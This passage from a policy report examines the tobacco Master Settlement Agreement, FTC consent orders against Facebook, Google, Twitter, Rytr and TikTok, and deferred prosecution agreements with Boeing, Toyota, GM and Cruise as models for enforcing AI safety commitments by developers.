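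California took R.J. Reynolds to court over its magazine advertising. In 2002 a judge found that the company had broken the agreement, ordered it to reduce teenagers' exposure to its advertisements and imposed a $20 million penalty. In February 2004 an appeals court upheld the finding that Reynolds had broken the agreement but told the judge to recalculate the penalty. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with R.J. Reynolds to Reduce Tobacco Ads*, the court reasoned that Reynolds must have intended to target teenagers because its advertisements reached them about as often as adults.

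Reynolds then settled for $11.4 million in penalties and $5.9 million in costs. It also agreed not to advertise in magazines where teenagers made up at least 15% of readers (California Healthline's *R.J. Reynolds Settles Advertising Lawsuit for $11.4M in Penalties*). More than five years after the original ban, California had a rule that anyone with readership figures could check.

The penalty equaled about half a day of the industry's 1999 marketing budget of $8.24 billion. That budget had grown by 22% in a year, according to *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China*. Spending rose by 73% on newspaper advertisements, 64% on direct mail and 34% on magazines. By 2004 the total reached $14.15 billion. The agreement closed some advertising channels but didn't limit what companies could spend on the others.

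The states did win some disputes more quickly. The Public Health Law Center notes that Brown & Williamson dropped its "B-Kool" campaign in 2000 after several states investigated it. The specific bans were also much easier to enforce than the ban on targeting teenagers, because an official can see whether a company has put up a billboard but needs data and a theory of intent to prove targeting.

### How the states came to depend on the companies

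The agreement let states spend the money on anything. In 2017 the average state received more than twice what federal health officials recommended for tobacco control, but spent about a quarter of the recommended amount. Seventeen states used none of their settlement money for tobacco control. A 2018 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that over 20 years states had spent 2.4% of their revenue from the settlement and tobacco taxes on preventing smoking or helping people quit.

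By 2010, eighteen states, the District of Columbia and three territories had also borrowed against the tobacco companies' future payments, issuing bonds totaling $40 billion. The payments shrink when people smoke less, so success in reducing smoking made the bonds harder to repay. In 2018 the companies paid close to $7.2 billion, less than the year's base amount of $9 billion. Rating agencies have downgraded many of the bonds.

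The states' dependence on payments from the tobacco companies influenced how they treated the companies in court. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. The company had to post a $12 billion bond to delay payment while it appealed, and it warned that the bond could bankrupt it and stop its payments to the states. Attorneys general who had sued Philip Morris a few years earlier asked for a smaller bond, and the judge reduced it. Dozens of states have also passed laws capping appeal bonds, and these caps protect the companies and therefore the states' income.

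These states acted because they stood to lose billions of dollars if another plaintiff won too much, not because they had changed their minds about smoking. Such caps can make it harder for private plaintiffs to collect, even though the agreement itself did not restrict their claims.

#### Disputes over the payments

The agreement also made the states protect the companies from competitors. A manufacturer that refused to join could have sold cheaper cigarettes because it owed the states nothing. States therefore had to pass laws making these manufacturers put money into escrow for each pack they sold. A state that didn't could lose up to 65% of its settlement payments.

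States had to enforce the law as well as pass it. Participating companies can dispute what they owe a state that fails to "diligently enforce" it, according to the Tobacco Law Blog, and arbitrators have spent years deciding whether states have done so. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Massachusetts NPM Adjustment Settlement Agreement* resolves disputes over payments for 2005 through 2023. The parties were still arbitrating the disputes for 2005 through 2007 when they drafted it.

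Washington State agreed to accept about $66 million from Philip Morris to settle disputes through 2015, after a $277 million deal with other manufacturers in April 2025. Arbitration over later years continues (Tobacco Reporter's *PM to Pay Washington $66M Under MSA Deal*). The states' lawyers have thus spent much of their time proving that they had policed the companies' competitors, which left less time to police the companies.

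### The federal racketeering case

The states could not release the federal government's claims. In September 1999 the Justice Department sued the cigarette companies, alleging that they had conspired since the 1950s to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. Redhead notes that the department based this charge largely on millions of industry documents that the states had uncovered.

Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had broken federal racketeering law. She found that they had started evading the 1998 agreement soon after signing it and were likely to keep deceiving people. She ordered them to publish corrections, but an earlier appeals ruling prevented her from making them give up past profits. An appeals court later upheld her racketeering ruling, as *Compromise or Capitulation* notes.

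Kessler's findings are strong evidence that the agreement did not by itself reform the companies. They also show the value of a limited release. If the 1998 agreement had ended every government's claims, the federal government could not have used the documents to bring its case.

### What carries over to AI

Cigarettes change slowly, so terms that made sense in 1998 mostly still applied ten years later. Even so, the agreement does not cover most e-cigarettes, because it defines a cigarette as something that contains tobacco, and they heat a liquid that contains nicotine but no tobacco leaf. AI products change much faster, so a settlement that regulated "chatbots" in 2026 might not cover the agents that replace them. It would need to define the company's duties by what its systems can do, or give someone the power to update the terms.

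Harm from AI is also harder to measure than youth smoking. Negotiators in 1997 could set a target for youth smoking because a university already surveyed students every year, independently of the tobacco companies. States could do something similar for chatbots by surveying teenagers or testing how models respond to users in crisis. But an annual count of AI catastrophes would be a poor measure of a developer's safety, since even a reckless developer could go ten years without one. Near misses are more frequent, but a surcharge on them would encourage developers to hide them, as punitive damages would.

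Four companies dominated the cigarette market, and the states could make companies that did not sign the settlement pay into escrow for every pack they sold. A handful of American AI developers could sign a similar agreement, but the escrow system would not work for a Chinese model that anyone can download for free, because there would be no sales on which to base the payments.

The lesson about money applies more directly to AI developers. If states received 2% of a developer's revenue, and a safety test suggested a three-month delay that would cost the company $3.4 billion in revenue, the states would lose $68 million by insisting on the delay. A fixed sum would avoid that conflict, although states would still want the company to stay in business long enough to pay it. The Meta settlement's payments are mostly fixed, which makes them better in this respect than the tobacco payments.

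Paying an independent body directly would also help, because legislatures could not divert the money. The tobacco foundation is a useful model, except that the agreement barred its public education fund from paying for the "vilification" of any company. An AI testing institute would need explicit permission to publish results that made a particular developer look bad.

Disclosure may be the easiest term to copy. The tobacco documents were useful to people who had no part in the settlement, and they remained useful even when states were slow to enforce other terms. AI developers also hold internal records, including test results and accounts of incidents, that would help regulators, researchers and future plaintiffs. But a developer could try to withhold most of them under a trade secret exception like the one in the tobacco agreement. States would need a narrower exception that protected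 model weights and dangerous technical details but not the results of safety tests.

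## Whether a regulator can enforce agreed conditions: FTC consent orders

An FTC consent order lets one national agency supervise a company, usually for 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks the terms. Google, Twitter and Facebook all came under such orders in 2011 or 2012, and the FTC later penalized all three for breaches. Facebook's outside assessors missed its breaches for years. The FTC can also cancel an order, as it did in December 2025 with one it had issued against an AI company a year earlier, because a new majority thought the original complaint had no legal basis.

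### How an order works

The FTC investigates a company and drafts a complaint alleging unfair or deceptive practices. The company can fight the complaint or negotiate a consent order, which the commissioners vote on. A company that negotiates accepts terms without admitting that it broke the law, and gives up most of its rights to challenge the order. Facebook waived "any further procedural steps" when it accepted its 2012 order, according to the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court.

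Privacy orders typically require a company to run a privacy program, keep records relevant to its compliance and answer the FTC's questions within ten days. Many also require an assessment by an outside firm every two years.

Gray's *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018) explains that a company almost never pays anything in an ordinary first privacy case unless consumers lost money directly. But once an agency order is in place, the government can seek a civil penalty for each violation. It has to prove only that the violation more likely than not occurred, even if nobody was harmed.

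In 2018 the maximum penalty was $41,484 per violation, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. For a company that misled 185 million users for five and a half years, the maximum would be about $7.7 trillion if each user counted as a violation, but about $83 million if the court saw one continuing failure and counted the days. Gray therefore warns against assuming that the threat of enormous penalties will deter companies.

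### Facebook's two orders

Facebook's first order became final in August 2012. It barred the company from misrepresenting how it shared personal information and required a reasonable privacy program. The FTC (2019) later alleged that Facebook soon broke the order. Four months after the order took effect, the company removed a notice from its main privacy page warning that apps used by a person's friends could see that person's information. The sharing continued, and even a user who chose the strictest privacy setting had to find a separate page to stop it.

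In April 2014 Facebook promised to end this access, but privately told developers of existing apps that they had another year. The FTC alleged some access lasted until at least June 2018. It also said Facebook often decided whether to enforce its rules against an app developer according to how much money the relationship brought in.

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The FTC investigated, and in July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Business takeaways from the FTC $5 billion settlement with Facebook* (2019), one of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it did little about the company's gains from misusing data. The law firm also noted that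 Facebook reported strong earnings the same day as the settlement. The penalty went to the Treasury, so the FTC did not come to depend on Facebook's payments the way the states had come to depend on payments from the tobacco companies.

The settlement included a new 20-year order with much stricter terms:

- an independent committee of the board oversees privacy, and only a supermajority of the board can remove its members;
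- Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify compliance every quarter, and faces personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certification;
- the company must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before introducing it;
- the company must document any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users, and send the record to the FTC within 30 days of discovering it.

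The personal certification goes further than the tobacco agreement, under which courts can't punish individual executives. An AI developer's chief executive could similarly certify that the company had run its agreed tests before each release.

### Why the assessors missed the problem

An early assessment found that Facebook's privacy program met or exceeded the order's requirements, according to IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*. In April 2017, the accounting firm PwC again found the company's controls effective, though Facebook had known for more than a year that Cambridge Analytica had its users' data. According to CPO Magazine, 30 of the report's 54 pages described how PwC had tested Facebook's practices. Those tests evidently did not cover the right things.

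Gray blames a type of review that auditors call an attestation, in which the company's managers make claims about their own program and the assessor looks for evidence that the claims are true. Google's managers made seven, including that the company had a written privacy program and that particular employees worked on it. An assessor could confirm all seven without asking whether users understood what Google did with their data.

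She illustrates the difference with passwords. An assessor checks whether a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to create an account with a weak one. At an AI developer, an assessor would check that the company has a policy on biological weapons, while an auditor would try to get the model to help with making such a weapon.

Google's first assessment had other weaknesses. The public version was only 22 pages long, though the company's products ranged from email to self-driving cars. The assessment covered a period when Google was tracking users of the Safari browser in breach of its order, but there is no mention of this in the public version. Facebook had to submit its later assessments only if the FTC asked for them, so the agency didn't automatically see every report.

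Gray's study has limits. She described it as a work in progress and could see only redacted versions of the assessments, which may have hidden some of the assessors' work. According to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, she had worked at the FTC but by 2018 worked for DuckDuckGo, which competes with Google in search. Still, Hoofnagle also warned in *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments* that policymakers mistake the assessments for formal audits.

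A weak assessment can be worse than none if the company later uses it as a defense. In a 2015 case against LifeLock, an identity protection company, FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued that the agency should not fault a company's data security after an outside assessor had approved it. Gray wants the FTC to rule out that defense and to hire and direct assessors itself, at the company's expense. Assessors would then be more like court-appointed or prosecutor-approved monitors.

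The FTC has adopted some stricter rules for assessments. In 2017 it took action against Upromise, a college savings service, partly because its assessments were too narrow, and required it to get FTC approval for the assessor and the design of the review. Facebook's 2019 order requires assessors to gather their own evidence rather than rely mainly on what managers tell them. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessors.

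These changes may have helped. By 2023, an evaluator had identified "several gaps and weaknesses" in Facebook's program, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. The earlier assessors had missed much more obvious problems.

### Google, Twitter and the value of a second case

Google and Twitter broke their orders in simpler ways than Facebook, and both paid much less.

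| | What the company did | Time before the public learned of it | Penalty | Share of the previous year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google (2012)** | Told Safari users it would not track them with advertising cookies, then did so | Months | $22.5 million | 0.06% |
| **Facebook (2019)** | Misled users about sharing their data with friends' apps | More than five years | $5 billion | 9% |
| **Twitter (2022)** | Used phone numbers and email addresses collected for security to target advertisements | About six years | $150 million | 3% |

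A Stanford researcher exposed Google's tracking, journalists uncovered the Cambridge Analytica affair, and Twitter disclosed its own misuse. Outside assessments found none of these breaches. Google's penalty equaled about five hours of its revenue, too little to deter a company of that size.

Defenders of consent orders can reply that the companies might have paid nothing without them. An order turns a vague legal duty into a specific promise, so the FTC only has to show that the company broke that promise. The company must also keep documents that cast doubt on its compliance, so it can't easily discard the evidence. If an order required an AI developer to test every new model and keep the results, the FTC could fairly easily prove that the developer had skipped a test.

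The advantage is smaller when the promise is vague. Google and Facebook promised "reasonably designed" privacy programs, and the government would have to prove that a program fell short of that standard. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down an FTC data security order as "unenforceably vague". The agency has since written more specific requirements, according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders*. The FTC also has to refer most penalty cases to the Justice Department, which can handle them differently than the agency would.

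Public Knowledge argues that the FTC lacks the resources to administer its orders properly, and that enforcement after a violation comes too late for the people harmed. The second point is more serious for AI, because a second case can punish a company that misused data but would do little good if the first breach had led to a catastrophe. Gray also points out that misuse of data often never comes to light, so the known cases don't show how often companies comply.

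A recent case in New Mexico also suggests that a government can win a large sum without a prior order. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times, including about data privacy and its investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). The next month a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty, though Meta can appeal (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). The FTC needs orders partly because it usually can't fine a company for a first act of deception. States that can seek penalties immediately, as many can in their suits against OpenAI, need them less.

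### The attempt to tighten Facebook's order

In May 2023 the FTC decided that the stricter order against Facebook, by then called Meta, was not enough. It alleged that some app developers had kept access to users' data until mid-2020, and that coding errors had let children on Messenger Kids talk to people their parents had not approved. It proposed to stop Meta from profiting from the data of anyone under 18. The proposal would also have barred Meta from launching new products until an assessor confirmed that its privacy program had no weaknesses.

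The FTC relied on a statute that lets it modify its own orders when facts or law have changed or when the public interest requires it. According to Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, the commissioners voted 3–0 to begin the process, but one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, questioned whether the restrictions on minors' data were closely enough related to the earlier violations. Privacy groups supported the proposal, and EPIC's *Coalition Letter Re* argued that a decade of repeated violations justified it.

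Meta replied that only a court could change the terms. A federal court had approved Meta's settlement with the FTC in April 2020, with the agency's order attached to the judgment as an exhibit. A trial judge ruled that he had no authority over the attached order, but in May 2025 the appeals court disagreed and told him to consider Meta's arguments. The government answered that Meta had settled knowing that the law allowed the FTC to modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that in November 2026 the two sides were still arguing over who controls the settlement.

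The FTC has spent three and a half years trying to update one order. The 2020 settlement might have avoided much of the delay by stating clearly who could modify it and on what grounds.

### The order against Rytr

The FTC can use the same power to cancel an order, which is much easier if the company agrees. Rytr sells an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the service gave users the means to deceive consumers and could generate reviews in bulk without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled without admitting liability and accepted a ban on selling any service for writing reviews or testimonials. The commissioners approved the order on 16 December 2024, with Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting.

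Ferguson became FTC chair the next month. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to review all its final orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The Rytr decision was the FTC's first action under that plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order*.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* mainly argues that the complaint never described a violation of the law. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive in at least three situations:

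- it supplies deceptive marketing material;
- its product is inherently deceptive;
- it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive.

The FTC found that none of these applied to Rytr. Rytr's tool could write an honest first draft for a customer to edit. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint didn't allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any deception. The agency also found no evidence of substantial injury to consumers. It concluded that an order that isn't based on a violation burdens innovation without protecting anyone.

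In his 2024 dissent, Ferguson said that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and word processors. This resembles Ball's argument that AI developers should not be held responsible for their customers' misuse. Ferguson's comparison is imperfect, because a pencil can't invent a customer's experience, but the original case was weak because it lacked evidence that anyone had used a false review.

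Even if the FTC was right about the law, the way it canceled the order is a problem for anyone who wants lasting safety terms. The agency relied on the public interest, over which it has broad discretion, rather than on new evidence about Rytr's product. A commissioner who had originally voted against the order now led the agency. Because Rytr consented, the FTC could skip the notice and 30-day response period that its rules otherwise require. Meta could delay tighter terms for years by objecting, but no one with a similar right opposed looser terms for Rytr.

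A 20-year order lasts as long as five presidential terms. If a developer agreed in 2027 to let outsiders test its models, a new FTC majority could release it from that promise in 2029. The developer would know this when it signed, so it might avoid expensive changes that would be hard to reverse.

### The TikTok decree

A court can make an agreement harder to cancel. Musical.ly, a video app that later became part of TikTok, paid $5.7 million in 2019 to settle FTC charges that it had illegally collected children's data. It also accepted a consent decree that requires reporting and record-keeping through 2029 (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). In 2024 the Justice Department sued TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, over further violations.

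The two sides agreed to a $400 million settlement in August 2026. TikTok would pay $300 million at once and the other $100 million only if a court ended the 2019 decree (Constantin 2026, *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*). The company's willingness to pay $100 million to end the decree suggests it found court supervision a real burden. The Justice Department supported ending the decree because TikTok had changed its ownership, management and privacy practices.

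MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that Judge George Wu rejected the settlement on 21 September. Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reports that he said the Department of Justice had given him no information about why he should end the decree. Rytr and the FTC also agreed to end an order, but they didn't need to persuade a judge.

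Gray notes that the FTC needs clear and convincing evidence to prove contempt of a court decree, and that it has trouble winning money through contempt in privacy cases. The government can win penalties for breach of an agency order on weaker evidence, but the agency can drop the order more easily. A court decree is therefore probably the better choice for an AI safety agreement meant to outlast an administration. The parties could make it easier to win money for a breach by setting a fixed payment for each missed test.

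### Orders against AI companies

The FTC has sometimes required companies to delete AI models along with the data used to build them. In 2021 it reached such a settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had developed facial recognition with its users' pictures. A 2022 settlement made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built with data it had illegally collected from children. By contrast, Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy pirated books but not the models it had trained.

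Deletion takes away what the company gained from breaking the law, and it doesn't need 20 years of supervision. A frontier developer might fear losing its best model more than any fine the FTC could realistically win. But the remedy works much better against illegal data collection than against dangerous abilities. A model trained entirely on lawful data can still help someone build a weapon, and deleting the developer's copy achieves little once the weights are public.

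Several of the FTC's AI cases in 2026 concern exaggerated marketing. In August the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring three firms, including Cox Media Group, to pay a total of $930,000 over allegedly false claims about an AI-powered "active listening" service. Growth Cave promised software that would automate almost all the work of running an online course, but users still had to upload advertisements and write messages themselves (DLA Piper, 2026). Orders in such cases require companies to describe their products honestly, but not to test them for dangerous behavior.

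The penalties can also be small when the company has little money. Air AI, a start-up accused of misleading small businesses, agreed to a settlement that included an $18 million judgment, but its operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest, according to CFO Dive. They also accepted a ban on marketing or selling business opportunities, which doesn't depend on how much they can pay.

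The FTC's current priorities could conflict with safety terms that a state obtains. In 2026 the agency proposed a policy under which a developer might be deceiving consumers if it steered a model's answers toward undisclosed ideological goals. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026), the proposal came from an executive order asking the FTC to explain how the law applies when developers change outputs to satisfy state requirements. A term that changed how a chatbot discussed a disputed subject might raise this problem, though a term requiring isolated test systems would not. The developer could reduce the risk by telling users about the change.

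## Whether the threat survives a breach: deferred prosecution agreements

A deferred prosecution agreement keeps a criminal charge on file for a few years while the company carries out its promises. The company usually admits the facts at the start, so a later trial should be easy to win. But prosecutors may still hold back, as they did with Boeing. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken an agreement it signed after two crashes killed 346 people. The department never took the company to trial, and in November 2025 a judge reluctantly let prosecutors drop the charge. The closest precedent to AI is the 2024 agreement with Cruise, a driverless-car developer that admitted giving a regulator a false report about a crash.

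### How an agreement works

The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with Boeing follows the usual steps:

1. Prosecutors file a charge in court, and the company gives up its right to a speedy trial.
2. The company signs a statement of facts admitting what it did. It can't dispute the statement if prosecutors later take it to trial.
3. The company pays a fine and sometimes compensation.
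4. For a fixed term, three years in Boeing's case, the company runs a compliance program, cooperates with investigators and reports on its progress. Prosecutors can also require a monitor.
5. If the company complies, prosecutors ask the judge to dismiss the charge. If it doesn't, they can extend the term by up to a year or prosecute.

Boeing agreed to let prosecutors decide, in their "sole discretion", whether it had breached the agreement. The prosecutors had to give written notice and consider the company's reply, but unlike the FTC when it seeks a penalty, they didn't have to prove the breach to a judge. If an AI developer skipped a promised test, prosecutors with this power could avoid a long court fight over what the promise meant.

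The agreement also closed off two ways for Boeing to escape. Boeing agreed to suspend the time limit for prosecution during the agreement's term and for a year afterward. It also had to require any buyer of a major part of its business to accept the same duties. The states lacked that protection when Character.AI went bankrupt.

A non-prosecution agreement contains similar promises, but prosecutors don't keep a charge on file. Normally no judge is involved at all.

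Judges have little say over deferred prosecution agreements either. In *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016), a Dutch aerospace company had admitted to illegal dealings with Iran, Sudan and Burma. A trial judge refused to approve its agreement because he thought the terms were far too lenient. The federal appeals court in Washington overruled him, holding that a judge can check whether delaying prosecution is really meant to let the company show good conduct, but can't reject the deal because he would have brought different charges. In an early round of the Boeing case, an appeals court order by Judge Higginson (2023) likewise denied trial judges the power to revise such agreements.

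British judges have more control. They must find that an agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. Congress could adopt the same test.

### Boeing

#### The 2021 agreement

The Justice Department's charge concerned software called MCAS, which could push down the nose of a 737 MAX without the pilot's input. Two Boeing technical pilots misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS while the FAA was deciding how much training airline pilots would need. The charge quotes a 2017 email in which a Boeing employee asked the FAA to "Delete MCAS" from a report. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019.

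Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, but about 70% of that was compensation for airlines, from which Boeing could subtract what it had already paid them. Another $500 million went to the victims' families. The fine was $243.6 million, which equaled what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. A fine of that size takes back the profit from a crime but adds no punishment, so it deters only a company that is certain to get caught.

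Among other reasons for deferring the charge, prosecutors cited Boeing's cooperation, which began only after the first six months of the investigation, and changes to its leadership and safety organization. They decided against a monitor partly because the misconduct was not "pervasive across the organization" and senior managers had not helped with it. Boeing would report on its own progress at least every three months.

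#### The finding of breach

On 5 January 2024, two days before the term of Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement ended, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors had six months after the term to decide whether Boeing had complied, and in May they declared a breach.

According to the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing's own risk assessments between 2021 and 2023 warned that assembling aircraft out of sequence could lead it to deliver unsafe planes. Senior executives still prioritized keeping planes moving through the factory over reducing out-of-sequence work. Compliance staff took no part in the assessments, so they never considered whether bad factory records could lead Boeing to make false statements to the FAA.

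Boeing had promised to prevent fraud, not to build planes well, so prosecutors had to connect poor manufacturing to the risk of fraud. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a business-friendly legal group, called the decision to declare a breach extraordinarily aggressive and suggested that the Alaska Airlines incident had influenced it as much as any breach. The victims' families, on the other side of the dispute, told the judge that the incident had forced the department to act. If both are roughly right, three years of company reports had not led prosecutors to find a breach, and a less visible failure might have gone unpunished. Outsiders also exposed Facebook's privacy violations after its assessors had missed them.

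#### The rejected guilty plea

After the breach, prosecutors could have taken Boeing to trial with its signed admission, but they negotiated a guilty plea instead. According to the Justice Department's plea papers, Boeing would have served three years' probation, hired a monitor, paid a second fine, and spent $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. The resulting criminal conviction would have carried out much of the original threat.

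A judge has far more power over a plea of this kind because accepting it commits him to a particular sentence. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2024), he gave two reasons:

- The department had promised to choose the monitor in keeping with its commitment to diversity and inclusion. O'Connor thought this would require it to consider race.
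- The deal gave the court too small a role. Prosecutors would have chosen the monitor and received the reports, Boeing could have struck out one of six candidates, and the judge could not have punished Boeing for ignoring the monitor's recommendations on fraud.

The second objection was a good one, because the department had supervised Boeing for three years without success. But rejecting the plea didn't lead to stronger supervision. The parties could have rewritten the two clauses and submitted another plea, but as Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* notes, the delay lasted long enough for the Trump administration to take office, and the next deal was much weaker.

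#### The 2025 agreement

The judge set a trial for June 2025. On 29 May Boeing and the department signed a non-prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would ask the judge to dismiss the charge.

| | **Rejected plea (2024)** | **Non-prosecution agreement (2025)** |
|---|---|---|
| **Criminal conviction** | Yes | No, though Boeing admits that it broke the law |
| **Outside supervision** | A monitor whom prosecutors would choose | A consultant whom Boeing chooses |
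| **Length** | Three years | Two years, with a possible third |
| **New fine** | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| **Spending on compliance, safety and quality** | $455 million | $455 million, including spending since July 2024 |
| **Further compensation for families** | For the judge to decide | $444.5 million |

The Justice Department explained its decision in its *Government Status Report and Consent Motion to Continue the Motions in Limine* (2025), saying that the agreement secured immediate benefits without the risk of losing at trial. It also said that Boeing had improved its compliance program and that the FAA now had full-time inspectors at each of the company's major factories. Relatives and lawyers speaking for more than 110 of the 346 victims supported the deal, wanted the case to end without a trial, or did not object. One relative wrote that "the grief resurfaces every time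 this case is discussed".

Other families wanted a trial. Their main arguments appear in Burns, Nicholson and colleagues (2025), in *Objection and Memorandum of Recognized Crime Victims' Representatives Naoise Connolly Ryan*:

- Boeing had signed a confession, so the risk of losing at trial was a pretext.
- The time limit for prosecution had expired, so prosecutors could not refile the charge if Boeing broke its promises again.
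- Boeing would escape an independent monitor and, in effect, pay the families to avoid a conviction.
- Prosecutors had promised not to try Boeing even if the judge refused to dismiss the charge, which made his decision meaningless.

The families also disputed the size of the fine. The department treated $487.2 million, the total of Boeing's two fines, as the legal maximum because it was twice what Boeing had saved. In 2024 the families' lawyer asked for up to $24.8 billion, a figure based on losses from the crashes.

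O'Connor agreed with much of this. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the department's fear of losing at trial "unserious". A jury had acquitted one of the technical pilots, but the pilot had argued that Boeing made him a scapegoat for its own failings. O'Connor also found it hard to believe that Boeing, having failed to reform under supervision, would do so with a consultant it had picked.

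He dismissed the charge anyway. Under the case law, he could refuse only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, for example by taking a bribe, or had failed to consult the victims. Judges can block a guilty plea they consider too weak but usually can't block a deal with no conviction, which gives a company a reason to prefer that kind of deal.

#### The families' appeals

The families lost again in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The appeals court held it was too late to challenge the 2021 agreement, because Boeing's breach had released the department from it. In 2023 the same court had told the families it was too early. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, called this a bait-and-switch in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The court also said the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review whether dismissing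 the charge was in the public interest. It refused a rehearing in May 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

In the ruling, the judges read the 2025 agreement as still letting prosecutors charge Boeing again if it breaks the new terms, because the time limit for bringing charges had not run out when the parties signed. Boeing may doubt that prosecutors would do so, since they had stronger grounds in 2024 but settled.

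The compensation is more certain. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the fund was ready to begin paying by September 2026. Each victim's estate will receive an equal share, about $1.3 million. Families who take the money keep any other claims they have against Boeing.

### Toyota and General Motors

Toyota and General Motors had also hidden safety problems, and prosecutors dropped the charges against both after three years without declaring a breach. Unlike Boeing, each company had to accept a monitor.

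Toyota paid $1.2 billion in 2014 for assuring customers that a recall had dealt with the "root cause" of sudden acceleration when it knew of similar problems in cars it hadn't recalled. General Motors paid $900 million in 2015 over an ignition switch that could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags, a defect it had kept from its regulator for nearly two years. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Prosecutors charged no individuals in either case.

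Toyota's monitor examined how the company reported safety problems and what it told the public about them. The General Motors monitor looked at recalls, the sharing of engineering data and the repair of used cars before resale. Both reported to prosecutors, and the public has learned very little about what they found. Such secrecy is normal. In 2017, for example, a federal appeals court kept a monitor's report on the bank HSBC sealed, although the trial judge had wanted to release a redacted version.

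The dismissals show that prosecutors were satisfied, but outsiders can't check whether they should have been. A later case also suggests how narrow a monitor's work can be. In 2021 Toyota agreed to pay $180 million for filing late reports about defects in its cars' emissions controls. The violations had continued until at least late 2015, more than a year into its agreement. The monitor didn't necessarily fail, because emissions were outside the monitor's task. A monitor who checks an AI developer's defenses against biological misuse might similarly have no reason to look at how the developer tests agents.

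### Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. Its software failed to detect that she was underneath, and the vehicle dragged her more than 20 feet as it pulled over.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. The company's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. Cruise gave the agency the full video the same day, but didn't correct the omission then or in a second report ten days after the crash.

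In November 2024 prosecutors charged the company with filing a false record to influence a federal investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* sets out the terms. For three years, Cruise had to:

- run a safety compliance program;
- report to prosecutors every year on its progress;
- cooperate with government investigations.

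It also paid a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors gave it credit for publishing the results of an internal investigation and for parting with the employees responsible. Their announcement doesn't mention a monitor.

The criminal case was probably the smallest of Cruise's problems. The highway safety agency had already fined it $1.5 million, and California had taken away its permit, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the business. A company with that much at stake would give up far more to keep its permit than to avoid a $500,000 criminal fine. No American frontier developer needs a permit to release a model, so prosecutors would have to rely more heavily on the charge.

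In December 2024, a month after the agreement, General Motors stopped funding the taxi service. It later moved Cruise's remaining work into its driver-assistance program. The three-year agreement runs until November 2027, but Cruise no longer operates the taxis that prompted it. It isn't publicly clear what the annual reports now cover, or whether prosecutors have changed the terms. Ending the taxi service also removed much of the prosecutors' leverage, because a conviction does little harm to a subsidiary that has stopped doing business with the public.

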